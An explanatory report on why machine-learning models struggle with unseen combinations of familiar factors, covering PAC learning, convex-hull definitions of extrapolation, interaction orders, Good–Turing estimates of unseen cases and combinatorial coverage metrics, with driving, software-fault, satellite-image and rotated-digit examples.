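# Combinatorial complexity and the limits of machine learning beyond the training data

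## What does it mean for a case to lie outside the training data?

In machine learning, developers fit a model to a collection of examples, called the training data, and then use it on cases outside that collection. Success on these new cases is called generalisation, and it depends heavily on how they differ from the training examples. Sometimes every element of a new case is familiar and only the arrangement is new. Such cases are unavoidable in systems with many interacting parts, like language, living cells, the atmosphere and road traffic, because the number of possible arrangements multiplies with each added part and soon exceeds the size of any dataset.

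### Describing a case

We can describe a driving scene recorded by a car's camera with four properties, called *factors*: the weather (clear, rain, fog or snow), the light (day, dusk or night), the road type (motorway, city street or country road) and the road users (cars only, cyclists, pedestrians or horse riders). Each factor takes one of several *values*. A *state* gives one value for every factor, such as rain, night, country road, cyclists. A *combination* gives values for two or more factors and may leave the others open. "Snow at night" is a two-way combination, and "snow at night on a motorway" is a three-way one. These four factors alone allow 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 states.

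Factors would cause little trouble if their effects simply added up. Suppose that a pedestrian detector misses 2% of pedestrians on clear days, 5% on rainy days and 6% on clear nights. Rain alone adds 3 percentage points and darkness alone adds 4, so if the effects add up, the detector should miss 9% on rainy nights. If it misses 15%, perhaps because wet asphalt throws headlight glare into the camera, the extra 6 points are an *interaction*, a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects. Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. Rain multiplies the miss rate by 2.5 and darkness multiplies it by 3, and 2% × 2.5 × 3 is 15%, so the same figures show no interaction when effects are measured as ratios. The *order* of an interaction is the number of factors one must consider together to see it. It is two in this example, and it would be three if the glare appeared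 only on country roads.

The *training distribution* gives the probability of each kind of case appearing in the training data. A company that films in a desert city will have a training distribution with a lot of sun and hardly any snow. The *support* of the distribution is the set of cases it can produce, however rarely. A finite dataset never shows the support directly. If 10,000 independently sampled scenes include no snowy nights, snowy nights may be impossible under the distribution or just rare. Even if their probability were 3 in 10,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding none. Researchers often call any case from a changed distribution *out-of-distribution* (OOD), but this report uses the term only for cases outside the support.

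### What the usual guarantee covers

The standard mathematical account of learning from examples goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who set out "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning in 1984. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes the original framework as distribution-free, meaning that its results hold whatever the probabilities of the different examples. However, the training and test examples must come from the same distribution, even if nobody knows what it is, as the textbook section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space* states.

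A short derivation shows why the condition matters. Let a learner choose from a finite set *H* of candidate rules and keep any rule that fits all *m* training examples. A rule that errs with probability above ε survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and it survives *m* independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is itself no more than e^(−ε*m*). The chance that any bad rule at all survives is therefore at most |*H*| e^(−ε*m*). To push that chance down to δ, the learner needs

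$$m \geq \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. For a yes-or-no question about each of the 144 driving states ("should the car slow down?") there are 2^144 possible rules. About 10,300 random scenes are then enough for 95% confidence that the surviving rule errs in at most 1% of cases.

That 1% is an average over the training distribution, and the derivation does not require errors to be spread evenly. A rule can meet the guarantee while being wrong on every snowy night, provided that snowy nights make up less than 1% of the distribution. States outside the support have probability zero, so errors there do not affect the average.

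There is much less theory for changed distributions. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* that researchers have studied at length the case where training and test distributions share a support and differ only in their probabilities, but that the case where the supports differ is harder. *Into the danger zone* (2026) observes that existing theory mostly addresses small shifts. Its own results on larger shifts depend on assumptions about the function to be learned, especially that it is very smooth. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes guaranteed extrapolation as an unsolved problem for deep networks in general.

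### Four kinds of novelty

| Kind of novelty | Driving example | Relation to the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a familiar state | One more rainy dusk on a city street with cyclists | Inside the support, common |
| Rare combination | Horse riders in snow at night, in a few scenes out of millions | Inside the support, improbable |
| Unseen combination of familiar values | Pedestrians on a foggy motorway, when the data contain pedestrians, fog and motorways but never all of them together | Outside the support, though each value is inside |
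| Unseen value | A sandstorm | Outside the support in a single factor |

The PAC guarantee was designed for new instances of familiar states. It formally covers rare combinations too, but each one affects the average so little that a model can fail on it and still score well. Together, these rare cases can still be common, and engineers call them the long tail.

What follows deals mainly with unseen combinations of familiar values, and nearly as much with rare combinations, because in practice a dataset often fails to separate the two. A model shows *compositional generalisation* when it answers correctly on new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues define a problem as compositional exactly when every component of the test cases takes only values that also occur in training. If the training data lacks a value that some component takes in the test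 cases, the problem is not compositional.

One demonstration used images of two simple shapes. A network received the position, shape, size and colour of both and had to draw the picture. In the training images, one shape always stayed in a fixed base configuration while the other varied. On new images of that type, the network reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Over all combinations of the two shapes, its R² was −0.5, even though every individual shape had been in the training data. A network with the rule for overlaying the shapes built in scored 0.95 over all combinations, so the data contained enough information for the task.

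A puzzle experiment distinguishes these kinds of case more precisely. In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) trained a small network on Sudoku-like 6 × 6 grids, each governed by two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. The input included a symbolic description of the active rules. The network solved 99.2% of new puzzles under rule sets from training and 98.5% under new sets of familiar rules. But a set of three rules can be new even though each pair within it has occurred in training. When the experimenters split the pool into two groups and never combined rules from different groups in training, the unseen pairs reduced accuracy on puzzles that mixed the groups to 67.6%, compared with 63.1% for a network with no information about the rules. The experiment used one architecture of about a million parameters and did not test large language models.

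Whether a case is an unseen combination or an unseen value depends on how it is described. An electric scooter is a new value if road users are listed by name, but it may be only a new combination of familiar values if they are described by speed, size and posture. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, found this effect in chemistry. They removed every material containing a given element from the training data and predicted the formation energies of those materials. One graph neural network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements they tested, although it had no data on how the missing element bonds. Its input described each element by properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, which placed the missing element among known ones. A language model that treated each element as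 a separate text token did worst in most of these tests. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because it lacked information about how similar the elements are.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and the convex hull

Many discussions of novelty use the older terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation". Their meaning is clear when there is only one numerical factor. If the data cover speeds from 30 to 90 km/h, a prediction for 60 km/h is interpolation and a prediction for 130 km/h is extrapolation. Deep networks are widely believed to be good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation, a belief that *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls a "folk-theory".

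When cases vary in several factors, the usual definitions of interpolation and extrapolation rely on the *convex hull* of the training points. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction for a case inside the hull counts as interpolation, and a prediction for a case outside it counts as extrapolation.

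Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that under this definition interpolation almost never happens. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the training points in even one direction, and there are more directions in higher dimensions. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a *d*-dimensional ball. As *d* grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of *N* earlier ones tends to zero if *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and to one if *N* is above it. The theorem describes the limit as *d* grows, but at *d* = 100 the threshold would be about 11 trillion points, and a 32 × 32-pixel colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

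Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues used a trained network that represented each ImageNet photograph as 512 numbers. When they picked 10 of those numbers at random, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since networks classify such photographs well, the researchers concluded that a photograph's position relative to the hull does not predict how well a network will generalise to it.

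The main reply is that they drew the hull in the wrong space. On this view, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* traces to the AI researcher François Chollet, natural data lie on a curved surface of few dimensions inside the large space, and a network interpolates along that surface. For example, each compass heading of a car corresponds to a point on a circle. If there is training data at every whole degree, a heading of 44.5° sits between two training points but just outside the hull, because the straight line from 44° to 45° cuts inside the circle. The centre of the circle is deep inside the hull but corresponds to no heading.

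Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested the reply on small image classifiers. He found that the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer could be compressed to between four and eight while keeping its accuracy. In the compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the training hull. This does not refute the earlier measurements, because the two sides measured different spaces. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that even data on a one-dimensional curve fall outside the hull if the curve bends through many dimensions. Whether a case counts as extrapolation therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

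For combinations, the hull is useless in a more basic way, because every unseen combination lies outside it, whether it differs from a training case in one factor or in all of them. If each factor is coded as 0 or 1, every combination is a corner of a cube with one dimension per factor. An average of corners equals 1 in a given coordinate only if all of those corners do, and the same is true for 0, so no corner is an average of other corners. The hull can also include regions with little or no data, as *Everything all at once* (2025), a study of mixed environmental exposures, notes.

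Better measures are based on how much training data lies near the new case. When Bonnasse-Gahot kept sixteen numbers instead of eight, about half the test images fell outside the hull, which allowed a direct comparison. Distance to the nearest training image was the main predictor of a correct classification, and hull membership was unreliable. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, reached a similar result for models that predict the forces on atoms. Almost no test configuration lay inside the hull once the description had 10 to 20 dimensions, which the models they examined needed to reach their best accuracy. The models' errors tended to be larger where the training data around a configuration was sparser.

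Density also explains much of the pattern in the materials tests. When magnesium was removed from the training data, 76% of the magnesium compounds still fell in regions that other materials covered well. When oxygen was removed, 87% of the oxygen compounds fell outside such regions, and the R² for these was close to zero. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish data that are new by a human label from data that are new in the model's own representation. They measured density on a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, and report that density correlates only imperfectly with error.

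Closeness to the training examples is a less reliable measure of familiarity when factors interact. A snowy night differs in only one factor from a snowy day or a clear night, so it has many close neighbours in a dataset with plenty of both. If snow and darkness interact strongly, predictions based on those neighbours will still be wrong. A test for novel combinations therefore has to record which values occurred together in training, in pairs, threes and larger groups, as well as the distance to the nearest example.

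## Why do interacting parts produce so many possible states?

Any value of one factor can occur with any value of another, so the number of states is the number of values for each factor, multiplied together. That is how the four driving factors gave 144 states. With *k* factors of *v* values each, there are *v*^*k* states. Ten factors with five values each have 5^10 = 9,765,625 states.

The total grows exponentially with the number of factors, because each new factor multiplies it by the number of values that factor can take. An eleventh factor with five values would bring the example to 48,828,125 states, and twenty such factors would give about 95 trillion. Adding a sixth value to one of the ten factors would increase the total by only 20%.

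Combinations of a few factors are much less numerous. To count the *t*-way combinations, first choose *t* of the *k* factors, which is possible in C(*k*,*t*) = *k*!/(*t*!(*k* − *t*)!) ways. Then give each chosen factor one of its *v* values, which is possible in *v*^*t* ways:

$$\text{number of } t\text{-way combinations} = \binom{k}{t}\,v^t$$

The example has 45 pairs of factors with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 two-way combinations. It has 120 triples of factors with 125 combinations each, or 15,000 three-way combinations. Going from ten factors to twenty would multiply the number of two-way combinations by only about four, to 4,750, but would multiply the number of states by almost ten million.

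Each state also contains many smaller combinations. One state of the ten-factor system includes 45 of the 1,125 two-way combinations. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this to a control panel with 34 on-off switches. The panel has about 17 billion possible settings, but 33 well-chosen ones include every on-off combination of any three switches.

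### Interaction makes the count a problem

A problem with a large number of possible states can still be easy to solve if its parts can be solved separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) compared two safes, each with ten dials of 100 settings and so 100^10 possible combinations. A burglar who tries combinations blindly on the first safe will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. The second safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can therefore solve the dials one at a time, with about 50 attempts for each, or 500 in total.

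Both safes have the same number of states. In the safe without the defect, setting nine dials correctly has the same effect as setting none correctly. The dials have an effect only when all ten are correct, which is a tenth-order interaction. In the defective safe, each click depends on a single dial.

We can make this comparison exact by writing a system's behaviour as a sum of terms of increasing order. For the pedestrian detector in the earlier example, with a clear day as the reference state, four coefficients describe the four miss rates: a starting value of 2, an effect of +3 for rain, an effect of +4 for darkness and an interaction of +6. Adding road type as a third factor with two values gives eight states and eight coefficients. One of the new coefficients is of third order and measures how much the interaction between rain and darkness changes from city streets to country roads.

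For *k* factors the general form is

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_k) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots k}(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

where *f*₀ is the value in the reference state and every other term is zero whenever one of its factors has its reference value. A factor with five values then has four separate effects, one for each departure from the reference. Two such factors have 25 combinations. The starting value and the 4 + 4 separate effects account for nine of these, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 free coefficients for the interaction. In general, a group of *t* factors adds (*v* − 1)^*t* coefficients, and there are C(*k*,*t*) such groups.

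For ten factors with five values each, the counts are as follows.

| Highest order of interaction | Coefficients added at this order | Total free coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 40 | 41 |
| 2 | 720 | 761 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 8,441 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 62,201 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 320,249 |
| 6 | 860,160 | 1,180,409 |
| 10 (unrestricted) | 1,048,576 | 9,765,625 |

The last total equals the number of states, and by the binomial theorem it always does:

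$$\sum_{t=0}^{k}\binom{k}{t}(v-1)^t = \bigl(1+(v-1)\bigr)^k = v^k$$

An observer who can measure the system without error and knows that it is additive needs only 41 measurements, one of the reference state and one of each of the 40 states that differ from it in a single factor. The observer can then calculate the values of the other 9,765,584 states by addition. If the interactions are unrestricted, even exact measurements of 9,765,624 states do not determine the value of the last one.

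These totals depend on the scale. On the ratio scale, where the detector's interaction disappears, three coefficients are enough. A good choice of scale can therefore simplify a problem, but such a scale may not exist.

Finding the coefficients can be hard even when few of them differ from zero. If every dial of the sound safe is wrong in the reference setting, and 1 stands for "open" and 0 for "closed", the expansion has only one nonzero coefficient, the tenth-order one for the correct setting. The safe therefore has a very short description, but the lower-order terms are all zero and give the burglar no hint of where to look.

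### Time, feedback and order

The counts so far describe a system at a single moment. Two successive snapshots of the ten-factor system have about 95 trillion possible combinations, as many as one snapshot of a twenty-factor system. A system with *N* possible states at each moment has *N*^*T* possible histories over *T* moments.

Feedback can also raise the order of interactions, because each step takes the result of the previous one as its input. Suppose ten lamps stand in a ring, and a lamp stays on only if it and its right-hand neighbour were both on at the previous step. After two steps, a lamp is on only if three neighbouring lamps were on at the start. After nine steps, it is on only if all ten were, so a pairwise rule has produced a tenth-order interaction between the starting state and the outcome.

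In some systems the order of events also matters. Kuhn and colleagues describe a test of a laptop system in which an operator had to start the computer, open an application, run a scan and connect five devices. Eight steps allow 8! = 40,320 orders. Many were impossible, since the scan cannot run before the application is open, and others were equivalent. About 7,000 remained, far too many to test when somebody has to connect the devices by hand. Ten devices could be connected in 3,628,800 orders, even without counting the other steps.

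Proteins show how quickly states accumulate. Cells regulate many proteins by attaching small chemical groups to them, binding other molecules to them or changing their shape, and several of these changes can be present at once. The enzyme CaMKII consists of two rings of six subunits. A fairly simple model gives each subunit two possible shapes, two sites that may each carry a phosphate group, and two ways of binding the protein calmodulin. That makes five yes-or-no features per subunit and 30 per ring, so one ring has 2^30 states, or about 1.07 billion. The complete enzyme has 2^60, about a billion billion, which is far more than the number of protein molecules in a cell. Only a tiny share of the states can therefore exist there at any one time.

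Biologists can still simulate such proteins because the rate of a reaction usually depends on only a few of the features. If calmodulin detaches at one rate from an open subunit and at another from a closed one, regardless of the phosphate groups, two rules cover that reaction for every subunit. Because each rule includes only the features that affect the rate, the number of rules grows with the number of distinct local effects, and modellers don't have to list the billion states.

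### Nearly decomposable systems

Simon's "empty world hypothesis" is that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description needs only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. In the ten-factor example, suppose that the factors form two groups of five, with interactions of any order allowed within each group but none between the groups. There are still 9,765,625 states, but the number of free coefficients falls to 6,249, a constant plus 3,124 for each group.

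Complete separation is rare, and Simon was more interested in systems whose groups interact weakly, which he called *nearly decomposable*. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room will have nearly the same temperature after several hours, while the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature will be nearly the same throughout the building.

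As the example shows, each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, here through their average temperatures. Tracking the temperatures in a building with 20 rooms of ten cubicles each would take 200 thermometers at first, but only 20 after a few hours. Aggregation also reduces the number of coefficients needed. If the two groups of five factors affect each other only through one known five-level summary value per group, the interaction between the groups adds just 16 coefficients to the 6,249.

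Weak connections become important over time, though. Someone who recorded the building for one hour would conclude that the rooms were independent, and would be wrong about the following week. Data from a short period can make a system look more decomposable than it is.

Simon conceded that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but argued that such systems are common because complex systems are more likely to arise if they can form from stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. One loses all his progress on a watch whenever the telephone interrupts him. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten units into a larger one, and loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of interruption is 1% at each part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon expected evolution to favour systems built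 from stable subsystems for the same reason, though he did not take the figure seriously as an estimate for biology.

He also saw a weakness in the evidence. People may find nearly decomposable systems everywhere partly because these are the ones they can understand. If important systems exist in which every part interacts strongly with every other, people may largely fail to observe them. Some familiar systems also fit the pattern only with exceptions. In an economy, most industries depend on a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them.

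### How many factors does a software failure involve?

Programmers who investigate a software failure can often list the conditions that trigger it, which gives a direct count of the factors in a real interaction. NIST began to collect such lists in 1999, starting with 15 years of medical device recalls. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices contained enough information to identify the conditions. Tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the faults in those 109 cases. Three faults required more than two conditions, and the most complex required four. According to *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009), that fault occurred when the device had administered a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was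 unchanged and the battery was charged.

Later studies covered other kinds of software. The table uses data collected in the 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues, and shows the percentage of failures that involved at most the stated number of factors.

| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
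| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The collision-avoidance figures come from a study of planted errors, while the other failures arose naturally. A separate set of 3,045 vulnerabilities that let attackers disable a service was simpler still. Of these, 93% involved one factor, and none involved more than three.

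NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the *interaction rule*: most failures involve one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) presents ten data sets in which no failure needed more than six factors. The pattern is useful for testing because, if every failure involves at most *t* factors and each factor has a short list of values, a set of tests that includes all *t*-way combinations will trigger every failure. This follows logically, but whether a given program's failures all involve at most *t* factors has to be determined by observation.

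One likely reason for the pattern is the way people write programs. A program chooses between actions with conditions such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and most conditions contain few variables. Of 7,685 conditions in the software of five airborne systems, 74.1% contained a single variable and 99.3% contained no more than four. But one contained 15 variables and another 19, so programmers can write conditions with many variables.

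Failure databases are also biased, because they contain only failures that somebody has triggered and reported. If a failure requires seven factors each to take one particular value out of ten, a random test has a one-in-ten-million chance of finding it. In *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, Kuhn and Reilly (2002) classified the 194 browser faults and 171 server faults, and warned that people may have been finding the easier ones first. They also identified an error in the opposite direction, since some server reports listed a whole configuration when perhaps only one or two settings mattered, which would make those faults look more complex than they were.

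The percentages also vary with a product's history. Kuhn reports that software with more testing or more users tends to have fewer single-factor failures, presumably because its developers have already fixed the easy ones. The medical devices are one exception, since they were already on the market but had simpler failures than a browser and a server still under development.

Even if interactions involved at most six factors, there would still be a lot to learn. In the ten-factor example, this limit leaves 1,180,409 coefficients, about 12% of the unrestricted number. With 20 factors of ten values each, it leaves only about two in ten billion, but that is still 21.5 billion coefficients. The limit therefore has to be combined with Simon's observation that most possible interactions are absent.

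The rule barely covers failures that depend on the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues mention the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, where a complex series of events blocked critical processes. A failure with one factor can also be hard to foresee. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a numerical conversion failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's. In the terms used earlier, that velocity was an unseen value rather than a new combination.

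The main uncertainty for machine learning is whether the explanation based on short conditions still applies. A neural network's code stays the same and its behaviour depends on numerical weights set during training, so programmers' habits do not keep the conditions short. In 2023, Kuhn listed whether failures of autonomous systems also involve only one to six factors as an open research question.

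## How much of that space does a dataset cover?

A dataset can contain a tiny share of a system's possible states and still cover most of the cases that occur in practice, because a few states are common and the rest are rare. In the system of ten factors with five values each, every factor might have one usual value, with probability 0.9, and four rare values, with probability 0.025 each. If the factors are independent, 10,000 recorded cases will contain about 1,390 different states on average. That is only 0.014% of the 9,765,625 possible states, but about 92% of new cases will be in one of them.

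### Why rare combinations are common together

If the ten factors describe road scenes, fog, a broken traffic light and a loose horse could be rare values of three different factors. Fog and a broken traffic light occur together with probability 0.025² = 1/1,600, so the pair should appear about six times in 10,000 records. The chance that it never appears is (1 − 1/1,600)^10,000, or about 0.002. All three occur together with probability 0.025³ = 1/64,000, and the chance that this combination never appears is (1 − 1/64,000)^10,000, or about 0.86.

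The same figures apply to every other triple of rare values. The 120 groups of three factors each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of rare values, which makes 7,680 rare triples. On average, about 6,570 of them will be missing from the records.

Any one of the missing triples occurs in only one new case in 64,000, but a new case contains some rare triple whenever three or more of its factors take rare values. This happens with exactly three factors in 5.7% of cases and with four or more in 1.3%. A case with exactly three rare values contains one rare triple, which is missing from the records with probability 0.86. A case with four rare values contains four rare triples, and at least one of them is almost certainly missing. The share of new cases with an unrecorded rare triple is therefore about

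$$0.057 \times 0.86 + 0.013 \approx 0.06$$

A car that passes through 1,000 such scenes a day would encounter about 60 that contain a rare triple absent from the records. Researchers who work on self-driving cars call the scarcity of data on dangerous situations the "curse of rarity".

Real factors are seldom independent. A storm can bring heavy rain, darkness and fallen branches at once, so the three will occur together more often than the product of their separate probabilities would suggest, both in the records and on the road.

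### Estimating the share of unseen cases

This calculation used known probabilities, which real datasets do not come with. Statisticians call the total probability of all the kinds of case absent from a sample the *missing mass*. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) — the paper — illustrates it with an urn of coloured balls, where the missing mass is the share of balls whose colour has not yet come up. According to *Just Wing It* (2024), Laplace was already working on the problem in 1814, and the breakthrough came in 1953 with a paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who shares the credit with Alan Turing. The *Good–Turing estimate* is the number of kinds seen exactly once, Φ₁, divided by the sample size *n*:

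$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}$$

This works because the next case is in almost the same position as a record removed from the sample. A removed record's kind is missing from the remaining records only if that kind occurred once, so Φ₁/*n* is the share of records that would have been new to the rest of the sample.

A kind with probability *p* appears exactly once in *n* records with probability *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Dividing by *n* gives its contribution to the expected value of the estimate, *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). The probability that the kind is absent from all *n* records and appears in the next one is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 for rare kinds. When the sample is large, common kinds contribute almost nothing to either sum over kinds.

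In the worked example, about 790 states will appear exactly once in the 10,000 records, which gives an estimate of 7.9% for the probability that the next case is in an unrecorded state. The true probability is also 7.9%. This is higher than the 6% for rare triples because a state can be new even if all its rare triples are on record. The estimate cannot be applied directly to triples because it requires each case to belong to exactly one kind, and each case contains 120 triples.

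*The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how Fisher, Corbet and Williams used the counts of rarely seen species to learn about the unseen part of an animal population. Efron and Thisted later took up the same problem for Shakespeare's vocabulary, treating his known writings as the sample and his words as the species.

The estimate requires no assumption about how probability is spread over the kinds (*Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence*, 2026). In simulations for *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), it stayed close to the true missing mass whether all kinds were equally likely or some were much more common than others. *NOVA* (2026), a study of the limits of discovery with AI, gives its error for *n* records as of order 1/√*n*, apart from logarithmic factors. That is one percentage point for 10,000 records, so the method cannot show that the total probability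 of unseen kinds is as low as one in a million.

The standard theory assumes that the cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but video frames are not independent. If a camera films a loose horse for 30 frames, the horse appears in 30 records and never counts as a kind seen once, so the estimate comes out too low. *Just Wing It* cites conditions under which the method still works when each case depends on the one before, but not every such sequence meets them.

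A change in the world after the recording ends is harder to deal with, because the records don't reflect it. Suppose every rare value in the example becomes twice as common. The set of possible states stays the same, but the share of new cases in unrecorded states rises from 7.9% to about 33%, while the estimate from the old records remains at 7.9%.

### Counting the missing combinations

Good–Turing estimates how often unseen cases will occur but does not identify them. For that, software testers use *t-way coverage*, which is the share of all possible *t*-way combinations that appear at least once in a dataset. If *D*ₜ is the set of *t*-way combinations in dataset *D*, and *U*ₜ is the set of all possible ones, then

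$$\text{coverage}_t(D) = \frac{|D_t|}{|U_t|}$$

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four on-off factors. There are six pairs of factors, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. The four records 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111 contain 19 of these combinations, so their two-way coverage is 79%. One of the five missing combinations has the first and second factors both on.

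Coverage falls quickly as *t* increases. In the worked example, 10,000 records cover 99.9% of two-way combinations, about 56% of three-way and about 24% of four-way. Kuhn and colleagues report a similar decline in tests that engineers at the train manufacturer Bombardier Transportation had written by hand. These tests covered 78.6% of two-way combinations on average, 57% of three-way, 40.2% of four-way and 13% of six-way. Even a set of nearly 7,500 tests for NASA spacecraft software lacked some two-way combinations.

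The total number of possible combinations is hard to count, because some combinations are impossible and nobody may know which. A driving simulation might include snow under cloudy skies and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. Kuhn and colleagues use this example to show that a combination missing from all the available data can still occur on the road.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing two datasets with each other instead. Their *set difference coverage* is the share of combinations in the target data, where the model will be used, that are missing from the training data. With *S* for the training data and *T* for the target data, it is

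$$\text{SDCC}_t(T \setminus S) = \frac{|T_t \setminus S_t|}{|T_t|}$$

Despite the name, a high value means poor coverage. The value is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the target data, and 1 if they contain none. Swapping the datasets usually changes it, which makes sense because a model may transfer well in one direction and badly in the other.

### Aircraft in Northern and Southern California

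Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues (2021), in *ATTL*, found such a difference in a set of satellite images. They trained networks to detect whether a 20 × 20-pixel image contained an aircraft. The set had 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A network trained on the southern images reached 98% accuracy on southern images and 92.19% on northern ones. A network trained on the northern images showed no such drop when tested on the southern ones, although the northern set was about half as large.

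The images came with no information except their location, so the researchers calculated twelve factors from the pixels: the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided the range of each factor into three equal bins and paired each bin with the label "plane" or "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 two-way combinations. The northern set contained 67 of these and the southern set 60. Eight of the 67 northern combinations (12%) were missing from the south, but only one of the 60 southern combinations (2%) was missing from the north.

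Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) list the eight combinations, all involving planes, in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. Four are planes in dark images, where average luminance, red, green or blue is low. The other four are planes in images where luminance, red, blue or hue varies most. In a summary titled *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech argue that the set difference could have predicted which direction of transfer would fail.

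But the eight missing pairs cannot account for most of the additional errors in the north. Ahamed and colleagues found these pairs in fewer than 100 northern images, less than 1% of the northern set, while accuracy fell by almost 6 percentage points. The missing pairs look more like a sign of a broader difference between the regions.

To try to close the gap, the researchers also moved every northern image with a missing combination of a given order into the training set, trained the network again and tested it on the remaining northern images. For comparison, they did the same with equal numbers of randomly chosen northern images. The table gives average accuracies over three training runs, for combinations that include the label as one factor.

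| Order of missing combinations | Images moved | Accuracy with targeted images (%) | Accuracy with random images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 94.22 | 94.12 |
| 4 | 395 | 96.47 | 94.90 |
| 5 | 879 | 97.08 | 96.15 |

The network did slightly better with 395 targeted images than with 879 random ones. But the test sets differed, because moving the targeted images into training removed them from the test. The advantage at order 4 was 1.6 points, or about 160 images, and would vanish if the network retrained on random images had failed on that many of the 395 images left out of the targeted test. Ahamed and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose keeping some of the images with missing combinations for a common test.

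### Rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) directly compared covered and uncovered images. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, then tested it on 10,000 digits at each of six rotation angles.

They described each image with four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map that groups similar images. To make the map, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They then reduced the compressed images to two dimensions and divided the square into 25 regions. Four factors give each image six two-way combinations, and an image counted as uncovered if at least one of the six was missing from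 the upright images. The table shows the results for five of the angles.

| Rotation | Uncovered images (of 10,000) | Accuracy on covered images (%) | Accuracy on uncovered images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 96 | 81 |
| 30° | 375 | 76 | 51 |
| 45° | 1,683 | 49 | 18 |
| 60° | 2,126 | 31 | 10 |
| 90° | 3,152 | 21 | 9 |

At every angle, the network did much worse on the uncovered images, so looking for missing combinations was a useful way to find hard cases. But accuracy on covered images also fell from 96% to 21%, even though all their pairs of values had occurred in training. High coverage on these four factors did not protect the network against a change that the factors described poorly.

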